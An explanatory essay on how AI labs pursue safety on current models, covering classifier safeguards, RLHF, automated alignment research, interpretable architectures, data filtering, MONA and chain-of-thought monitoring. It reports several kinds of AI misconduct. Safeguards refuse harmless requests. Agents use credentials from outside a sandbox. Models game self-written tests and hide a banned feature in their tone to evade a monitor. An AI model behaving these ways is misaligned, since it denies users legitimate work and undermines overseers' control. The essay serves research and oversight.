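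How much a safeguard hinders users depends heavily on how well its developers target it, and refusal rates vary widely even among one company's models. In a test described in *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 76% of toxin sequences and 6.6% of harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% and 37.6%. Sonnet therefore refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus but only slightly more toxins. The older Haiku 4.5 refused no toxins.

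### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells one model both with and without strong safeguards, which comes close to a direct comparison. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model at the same price. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to anyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request, the user usually gets a worse answer rather than none, because a weaker model responds instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology).

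The loss was easy to see when Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards, and acknowledged that some of the requests affected would be harmless. Asking "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such errors but still barred work in virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The size of that cut suggests that imprecise filters caused much of the early loss.

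Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are just as robust. These are relative reductions, so the share of requests still blocked depends on the earlier share. If Fable 5.1 had blocked 2% of requests, Fable 5.2 would block 0.9%.

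The same release includes safety progress that would matter to businesses that give agents access to their computers. Anthropic put the models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that an agent is supposed to stay within. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Some of the drop may come from the models recognizing that they were being tested, since the 5.2 models expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model.

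One of Fable 5's safeguards may have served Anthropic better than its users. The company planned to weaken the model's answers to people who appeared to be developing frontier language models, without telling them. Understanding AI took this as a sign that Anthropic was worried about rivals building competing models, while Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's stated concern about speeding up AI development as a whole. After a backlash, Anthropic began openly passing these requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

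### Does useful safety work speed up dangerous systems?

Critics of RLHF argue that it did more for the AI race than for safety. One person commenting on the forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* credited the method with most of ChatGPT's success. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, beyond what would have happened otherwise. The post itself played down RLHF's commercial importance, arguing that imitating good examples works nearly as well. But InstructGPT's raters preferred the full method to a baseline trained by imitation about 73% of the time, which counts against that argument.

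A reply in the same discussion said that OpenAI's product researchers would have built RLHF, or something equally good, without safety researchers. This is plausible, since the 2017 paper presented the method as a way to extend reinforcement learning to more tasks, which would have attracted people with no interest in safety. But if others would have built RLHF anyway, the safety researchers deserve less blame for the race and also less credit for making chatbots better behaved.

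Supporters of useful safety work also point out that a safety method protects no one unless companies adopt it. A company is far more likely to keep a classifier that adds 1% to its computing bill than one that adds nearly a quarter. But safeguards can also make a company more willing to sell a risky model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer an earlier Mythos model to the general public because of its hacking ability, and in June it sold a model of that class, Fable, to everyone, with safeguards attached. thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the realistic alternative to Fable was the weaker Opus, not an unrestricted Mythos. On that view, even a filter that adds nothing to a model's abilities gave Anthropic a stronger product to sell and gave the public access to a more powerful system.

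## Why do labs say they work on the models they already have?

RLHF gave companies a commercial reason to keep refining the models they sell, but labs give other reasons in their published strategies. They expect powerful AI to come from the approach that now dominates, perhaps soon. They also argue that researchers have to develop safety methods on real, capable models, and that companies will not use a safe system that is much weaker or more expensive than an unsafe one. If all of this is right, safety research on a different kind of system is probably a poor use of limited time.

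### Prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on RLHF, made an early version of the argument in November 2016. He used the name "prosaic AGI" for general AI that people could build by running known kinds of learning algorithm with far more computing power, without learning anything new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10% and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

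Part of his reasoning was about timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work could matter ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as it would if AI arrived later, and he thought prosaic AGI was much more probable if AI arrived early. If early arrival had a 30% probability, for example, its weight would be 0.3 × 10 = 3, against 0.7 for late arrival, so about 81% of the value of the work would come from the case where AI arrives early.

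Christiano also argued that guessing wrong about the details would not set research back much. A researcher who does not know which of several network architectures will win can work on the most likely one. If it has probability *p* of winning, knowing the winner in advance would have made the research at most 1/*p* times as productive, or four times if the probability is one in four. He did get one large detail wrong, because he expected reinforcement learning to do most of the training and pretraining on text turned out to do much of it. RLHF still carried over from simulated robots to chatbots.

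Christiano did not think researchers needed powerful models to start. Having the finished system might let them work several times faster, but nobody yet had a method specific enough to write as code, and he saw no reason why a bigger model would supply the missing ideas. His argument therefore applies equally to a professor with a few rented chips and to a frontier lab. The labs added the premise that the research needs powerful models, which makes it expensive.

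### Will the recipe last?

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have defended the first premise in the most detail. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that the current paradigm will remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future. They describe a paradigm in which developers scale up computing power and data, use learning and search to turn these into abilities, and invent algorithms that use computing power and data more efficiently.

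| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| More computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past progress | Computing power for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024 |
| These inputs can keep growing at past rates until about 2030 | A study of power, chips, data and latency found room for a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's |
| Further growth will keep improving capabilities | The record so far |
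| The current paradigm has a head start in skills and capital | The cost of training frontier systems rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024 |
| Continued progress weakens the incentive to invest in alternatives | Alternatives are riskier, take longer to pay off and could strand existing investments |
| No mature alternative shows similar promise | The team knows of none |

The first three claims have held up. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster in 2026 than before. Kaplan credits algorithms more than chips for recent gains, but algorithms are one of the inputs on the list.

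The last three are about where money and talent go, and the labs decide much of that themselves. If every lab invests nothing in alternatives because it expects them to stay immature for lack of investment, they will stay immature whatever their merits. Shah and colleagues mention that rising training costs give investors a reason to look for a cheaper paradigm, but they still expect the current one to attract the vast majority of research investment.

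DeepMind also defines the current paradigm very broadly. Its two examples of a rival paradigm are computer emulations of human minds and systems that make minimal use of learning. Scientist AI would still learn from data with a great deal of computing power, so it probably falls inside the current paradigm, and a transformer with sparse connections certainly does. Even if DeepMind is right about the paradigm, it would still be free to change a model's pretraining, architecture or purpose to make the model safer.

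The assumption could fail in two ways. If progress stalls, much of the plan becomes irrelevant, but much of the danger also goes away. The worse case is that another paradigm takes over. Many of the plans would then no longer fit, and Shah and colleagues say they would need to fundamentally reconsider their approach. Research on other designs helps prepare for that case. They accept that longer-term research deserves investment, and name agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods, but they think a frontier developer should put its main effort elsewhere.

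### How much time is left

DeepMind leaves alternatives out of its main plan more because time may be short than because of the current paradigm. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want "anytime" methods, which engineers could put in place at short notice. They acknowledge that some other approaches could offer more robust theoretical guarantees, but say it is unclear whether these will be ready. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade above 10%. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by March 2025, OpenAI expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years.

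If the deadline always seems a few years away, labs may never start slow projects. In 2016 Christiano gave prosaic AGI a significant chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years, and a ten-year project on a different design that started then would be finishing now. A defender of the labs can reply that a half-developed monitoring method still catches some bad behaviour, while a half-finished design protects nobody. That is a good reason to put most researchers, but not all, on methods that are useful early.

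The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that took up AI alignment around 2003, concentrated from 2013 on agent foundations, the mathematical study of agency. It later decided that too little time remained for this slow work. In an April 2024 newsletter, it called itself "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve alignment in time, and made public communication and policy its top priority. By June, readers commenting on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) were wishing a separate agent foundations team well.

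In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that it still supported some alignment research but considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists recent work including interviews, a planned debate on banning superintelligence and six papers from its technical governance team.

This only partly supports the labs. The institute best known for seeking a different foundation agrees that the search is too slow, but it thinks refinement is too slow as well. Short timelines weaken the case for a slow alternative, but they favour refinement only if it can succeed in the time left.

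### Experiments on capable models

Anthropic said a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier models. Some of the most serious safety problems may only arise in systems near human level. Some methods only work on large models, including Constitutional AI and debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to prove it. Interpretability and reinforcement learning require work on the model itself, so access through a commercial interface is not enough.

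Anthropic also distrusts theory without experiments. For years, many researchers assumed on theoretical grounds that neural networks would get stuck in local minima, settings where every small adjustment makes the network worse even though better settings exist. Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, came as a surprise.

OpenAI applies the argument to product releases as well as experiments. When it expected AGI to arrive as a single sudden event, it at first held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and says the way to make the next one safe is to release the current one and learn from it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history, Fortune (2025) reported. He argued that the new account biases OpenAI towards releasing a model unless someone has incontrovertible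 evidence of immediate danger. A lab can experiment on a model for months without selling it, so the case for experiments does not settle this dispute.

MIRI's older objection is that methods tuned on weak models will fail on strong ones. In a MIRI research agenda, Taylor et al. (2016) ruled out long-term solutions that depend on the system not knowing a discoverable fact or being unable to think of a strategy. This rules out relying on a behavioural test that works because the model does not recognise it as a test. Kaplan's largest Claude model scored highest on awareness of being evaluated.

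Shah and colleagues base their case for working on current models on an assumption they call approximate continuity. They expect no large jump in general capability if computing power and research effort grow gradually, even if progress is fast in calendar time. Each new model should then be somewhat stronger than the last, so researchers should be able to find a method's flaws before the stakes become extreme. Shah and colleagues plan for the next several scales of model and leave superintelligence for later.

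This is in tension with Anthropic's case for frontier research, which rests partly on the claim that large models differ from small ones, sometimes through sudden and unpredictable changes. Both can be true if overall ability rises smoothly while particular behaviours appear abruptly. But then tests on this year's model would be least useful for predicting those abrupt behaviours, which are the ones that matter most in next year's model.

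OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case that both sides could cite. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations, added monitoring of whole task runs and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment, and it did find and respond to the failures. But MIRI would have predicted that existing tests would miss what a more persistent model did, and OpenAI could respond only because staff were able to see the failures.

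People at MIRI have also complained that nearly everyone in the field adopts convenient assumptions, for instance that good behaviour will carry over to new situations as well as skill does. Nobody knows which direction will work, so they want many researchers to try approaches that are each unlikely to succeed, so that the field can move to whichever one does. Christiano replied in 2016 that nobody had shown prosaic alignment to be infeasible. Infeasibility is hard to show, because it requires ruling out every method anyone might invent.

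Part of this disagreement is about what would count as success. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano says he thinks MIRI wants a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, whereas he only wants to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. He also expects several "saving throws", meaning that if one thing goes wrong, another may still prevent a catastrophe. Settling for imperfect methods on ordinary models can be reasonable by his standard, but not by the one he attributes to MIRI.

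### Goals that nobody chose

Yoshua Bengio objects to how today's models are trained. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, who sometimes lie and who want to stay alive. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, including unintended behaviour. He argues that either stage can leave a capable system with unwanted goals, such as preserving itself, so his Scientist AI would have no goals.

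The labs share much of this diagnosis. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that language models had already shown behaviours ranging from self-preservation to deception, and that these surely arose from the training data. To address them, it proposed process-oriented learning, which rewards steps that a person can follow and approve. A system trained by outcome to trade shares is rewarded for profit, however it makes it. A system trained by process is rewarded for each piece of analysis that an expert accepts, so it should earn nothing for acquiring inside information. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising path to safe systems somewhat beyond human level. Labs have since leaned the other way in at least one important area, training coding models on whether the finished program passes its tests.

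In reply to worries like Bengio's, some alignment researchers argue that reward adjusts whatever computation produced the rewarded behaviour rather than giving the system a goal, so a model that earns a lot of reward need not be seeking it. Christiano agrees, but sees a huge gap between this and knowing how to choose rewards that make a system do what people want. The argument weakens confident forecasts of good goals as much as confident forecasts of bad ones.

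### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues used "alignment tax" for the test scores that InstructGPT lost in training. In debates about strategy, the term covers any extra resources a safe system needs, or performance it loses, compared with an unsafe one. Christiano argued in 2016 that even a moderate tax could be fatal. If all developers agreed to restrict their systems enough to keep control of them, anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, so a few defectors might overtake the honest majority. For example, if defectors' systems start with 5% of all resources and triple them each year while restricted systems double theirs, the defectors control more than half during the eighth year.

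Christiano therefore hoped for methods whose extra work grows more slowly than the system does. If training takes *C* units of work and alignment adds √*C*, the tax is 10% when *C* is 100 and 1% when *C* is 10,000. Methods added to a standard model have a large advantage because they keep all its abilities. The extra computing they need can also be reduced. Anthropic, for example, removed most of what its first jailbreak classifiers needed. A new design's tax initially includes every ability of the standard model that it lacks.

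Companies will accept some of this tax, however, as OpenAI does in monitoring its agents and Anthropic does with Fable's safeguards. The pressure to avoid the tax also depends on the rules, since a requirement that binds every competitor removes the advantage of skipping it. Shah and colleagues call for shared standards to prevent a race to the bottom, and consider governance at least as important as technical work. A lab that rejects a design because rivals would undercut it is therefore predicting how regulation will develop, as well as how technology will.

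Christiano also argued for working on current models even if they prove impossible to align, because AI researchers would probably need very strong evidence of that before they seriously pursued a different approach or discussed the coordination it would require. Anthropic similarly committed to gathering the evidence and warning others in what it called the pessimistic scenario, in which safety is essentially unsolvable.

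On this view, refining today's models is also how people would learn that an alternative is needed. But that need is hard to recognise. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and it named no result that would distinguish the two. If it did conclude that an alternative was needed, it would also have to tell its customers that nobody could make its main product safe.

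### Current models as alignment researchers

The labs also hope to use their current models for safety research. Shah and colleagues expect AI eventually to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, with each aligned generation helping to align the next. They note that this "bootstrapping" needs an aligned model, because monitoring might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm but would not make it do its best research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they want models to help because they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them.

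Wen and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which resembles the problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The study measured the share of a performance gap that a method recovers, (*S* − *W*) / (*T* − *W*), where *W* is the weak model's score, *T* is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and *S* is its score after training on the weak model's answers. If *W* is 60 and *T* is 80, an *S* of 79.4 gives 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000.

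In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the approach to ten problems that benchmarks already measure, including deception, prompt injection and sycophancy. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again.

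The score on each benchmark was how much of the distance to a perfect result the method closed, as a fraction, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean penalizes neglecting one benchmark more than an ordinary average does. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents never saw and to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the automated method closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents.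 The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts.

The fixes also seem to have made the models less capable, an effect known as an alignment tax. Anthropic's summary says they did not degrade capabilities, but the check behind this claim could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten of the winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Any single drop could be noise, but drops with all ten methods are much harder to explain that way.

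In a trial closer to a lab's real conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. That early version reached an alignment score of 65% in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

In the ten-failure study, the researchers had chosen the problem and the measure of success before the agents began. Choosing is harder for current models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so even the best score is barely distinguishable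 from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

The human standard is also unreliable. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals in pairs. The 77% figure applies to opinions they held strongly after discussion, on pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

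*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a team centred at Princeton, describes a different test with a similar result. The team gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars in computing credit and six days. The original authors reviewed and rejected both resulting papers. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

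### Does automation favour problems that are easy to score?

Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid a human researcher. At those rates, a million dollars buys 250,000 agent-hours on a problem with a benchmark, or about 6,700 human hours on a problem without one. As work on problems with benchmarks gets cheaper, a lab that counts results will see more and more of them come from that work.

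The benchmarks also describe the failures of existing models. Chen and colleagues warn that failures new to the most capable systems may have no benchmark for the agents to optimise. Even with a benchmark, the agents kept to familiar methods, and for sycophancy 98% of their methods used one technique from the literature. The TASTE proposals also favour familiar work, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them from prompts based largely on proposals in Anthropic's fellowship programme. A good score would show that a model can rank the kind of project the company already runs, but would reveal little about whether it could recognise a promising alternative design.

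One response is to find ways to score more problems. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asks researchers to turn conceptual questions into measurable tasks, including tests against models that may be trying to deceive their examiners. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated researchers to test and improve the evaluation methods themselves. It also treats scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers, as a separate obstacle. A scheming model would have reason to do this evaluation work badly.

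Work on alternative designs can also be easy to score, though. A computer can check a formal proof more reliably than any benchmark can measure deception, and OpenAI suggested in 2025 that future AI might make formal verification practical at a scale humans could not manage. Automated research could then help Guaranteed Safe AI as much as post-training. But someone would still have to state correctly what the proof should establish about the world, and that task is closer to the open-ended judgement that agents lack than to the repeated scoring they do well.

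## Have labs changed the model itself for safety's sake?

The labs' stated reasons all favour working on the models they already have, yet their researchers have sometimes changed the model's design to make it safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried new architectures, Anthropic has removed dangerous material from pretraining data, and Google DeepMind has tested a different training objective. These changes fall at steps 3 and 4 of the five-step scale and are the best evidence against the view that labs only refine finished models. The strength of that evidence depends on the trade-offs of each change and whether it reached a model that people use.

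### Anthropic's more readable neurons

A neuron is a unit in a network that outputs a number, its activation, for each token. Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron represented one concept, but many neurons in an ordinary transformer respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which causes some interference between concepts.

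Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage superposition by changing the architecture. They reasoned that researchers trying to reverse-engineer these networks can also choose how to build them. They replaced the activation function, which determines how strongly each neuron passes on its input. The usual function treats each neuron separately, but their replacement, SoLU, makes neurons compete by multiplying each input *x*ᵢ by its softmax share, exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*x*ⱼ).

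If four neurons receive the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the first has a share of 0.95 and passes on 3.8, almost its full value. If they receive (1, 1, 1, 1), each has a share of one quarter and passes on 0.25. A concept spread over four neurons therefore shrinks much more than a concept on one, which pushes training toward giving concepts their own neurons.

Used alone, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a second normalisation step, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. With this step, SoLU models of up to 50 billion weights performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

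To test readability, team members looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which kind of model it came from. They had a minute or two to decide whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers. The team checked 60 neurons per model, so the gain in the largest model amounts to about five neurons and could easily be chance.

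The normalisation step also allowed superposition to return. It scales up whatever SoLU has shrunk, so a concept spread over many neurons can pass through SoLU as tiny activations and then be enlarged again. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", but after normalisation many of its weaker activations had nothing to do with either word. Elhage and colleagues warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had seen everything.

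Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because one can learn little from a neuron's strongest activations about what it does the rest of the time. A later Anthropic paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, returned to studying trained models instead of changing their design, and looked for better units than neurons inside small transformers. Elhage and colleagues did not report using SoLU in a product, though they had designed it to be adopted. They thought it would be hard to persuade a company to spend millions of dollars more on a model that was easier to interpret but no more capable.

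### OpenAI's sparse networks

OpenAI's attempt, three years later, gave up performance for much greater readability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, which left about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron has only a few connections as a result, which makes it hard for the network to spread a concept widely.

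The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chose between two possible next tokens. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

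One task was to close a piece of quoted text. Python programmers can open a string with a single or a double quotation mark, but they have to close it with the same kind. The complete circuit for this has 12 nodes, such as neurons, and nine connections. It works in two stages:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. The "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
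2. In a later layer, an attention head (a component that collects information from earlier tokens) uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the end of the text. A positive value makes the network predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

An example with invented numbers shows how the second stage finds the right token. Suppose a string opens with a single quotation mark, followed by four other tokens. The detector is 1 on the mark and 0 on the others. The head multiplies these values by 6 and applies a softmax, so the mark gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4), or 99% of the head's attention. If the classifier is −1 on the mark, the head copies −0.99 and the network closes the string with a single quotation mark.

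Keeping only the circuit preserved the model's performance on the task, and deleting only the circuit badly damaged it. The researchers also used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict a mistake. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. Two open brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.02 over a hundred. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation of what a neuron does.

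Sparse models need too much computing power to be practical as products. They take 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce this, but they consider the models unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020. Even in these small models, each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time, and they had picked those three because they looked simple.

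OpenAI's team proposes using sparse models mainly to understand ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They suggest building such a sparse partner to study a narrow but important behaviour of a frontier model, such as deception, in which case the product itself would keep its conventional architecture.

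A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. This strengthens the case that sparse networks are readable, but it does not reduce the compute they need.

### Removing dangerous material before pretraining

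Filtering pretraining data changes what a model learns from but not its architecture. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model scored every document for harmfulness, and the team discarded those above a threshold. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

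| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge (guessing scores 25%) | 33.7% | 30.8% |
| General knowledge, natural science, prose, code and mathematics | Baseline | No significant drop |

The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered model 5.8 points above, so filtering removed a third of the measured knowledge, which is the basis of Anthropic's 33% figure. Even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of weapons, however. The result shows that filtering need not harm a model's other abilities, but it is weaker evidence of how filtering would affect a model with much more knowledge of weapons.

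Choosing what to remove was also harder than it looked. The best classifier on test documents written by a language model was a large model given a written description of harmful content. It was too expensive to run on all the data, so the team used it to double-check what the small classifier had flagged. This two-stage filter slightly increased the model's weapons knowledge. The team suspects this happened because real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

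*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A model with 1.8 billion weights needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach a given level of medical ability on the filtered data as on unfiltered data. This slowdown grew with model size, which is more encouraging than the result for SoLU, whose benefit shrank as models grew.

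Filtering can also require little extra computing. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a filter for more than 400 million documents that added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A list of about 6,000 terms cleared around 90% of the documents, so a classifier had to check only the rest.

OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data for its 2025 open-weights model, according to the model's documentation. Filtering matters most for models like this one that anyone can download, since users can strip out safety training and run the model without any outside classifier. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had also hinted at some filtering in its commercial model GPT-4o, but that labs are too secretive about pretraining for outsiders to know how common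 this is. Anthropic presented its own filtering work as an experiment on medium-sized models, not as a description of how it trains Claude.

A lab has a commercial reason to prefer classifiers to filtering pretraining data. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so filtering out the relevant biology would also take it away from the biomedical researchers who use Mythos, and serving both groups would then require two pretraining runs. Filtering is also less useful for an agent that can search the web, because the agent may find what its training data left out.

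### Rewarding one step at a time

Google DeepMind has tried changing the objective of reinforcement learning with a method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). It applies during post-training, but it changes both what earns reward and how far ahead rewards count.

At each step of a task, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected total reward from that step to the end. This teaches a system to plan, but also to use early steps to set up cheating later. MONA gives each action credit only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is based on how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer judges the action before seeing its results.

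*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on a two-step programming task. The model first writes tests for a program, and another language model scores whether those tests are correct. The first model then writes the program and is scored on how many of its own tests the program passes. Neither score measures whether the tests cover the whole problem, so the model can cheat by writing tests that are correct but very easy.

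| Invented scores | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: correctness of the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Step 2: share of tests passed | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit for the tests in ordinary training | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Credit for the tests in MONA | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training pushes the model towards easy tests because they raise the second score. MONA does not reward the model for making its later work easier. If the overseer also gave some credit for coverage, MONA would reward thorough tests.

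The team trained Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with each method. Ordinary training earned higher scores on the model's own tests but produced worse programs, as measured by good tests it had never seen. The setup was somewhat artificial because the researchers first told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for training to improve it.

In a second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one and then used the tone to decide, which the monitor almost never penalised. The model trained with MONA decided about as well as possible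 without knowing nationality, and switching an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

How well MONA prevents cheating depends heavily on where the approval comes from. In one experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model then made. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary, and the cheating came back. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected answers.

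A model trained with MONA misses good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which experts took for a blunder until they saw how the game developed. MONA would probably not have taught it that move. They recommend better monitoring for today's systems and advise against training them with MONA, except perhaps where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They developed MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. A lab that waits until then to use it, however, will lose performance just when long-range planning is most valuable.

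### Keeping the model's reasoning in words

A lab can also protect safety by not adopting an architecture that would make its models harder to monitor. Monitoring a model's chain of thought works partly because of a limit in the ordinary transformer. Information passes up through the layers once for each token, and a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down. A model with 100 layers can perform at most roughly 100 steps in a row before it has to write something. Longer reasoning has to pass through the text, where another program can look for signs of deception or sabotage.

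Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that newer designs could remove this limit. Some models reason in long lists of numbers rather than words, and might never need to write down any of their thoughts. The researchers asked developers to build tests of how easily a monitor can use a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release), and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They also asked any developer that went ahead with an architecture whose reasoning was hard to monitor to explain that decision in the system card.

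These were requests signed by individuals, so no company promised anything. The signers also thought a small loss of monitorability could be worth it if training a model's reasoning directly made the model much better aligned.

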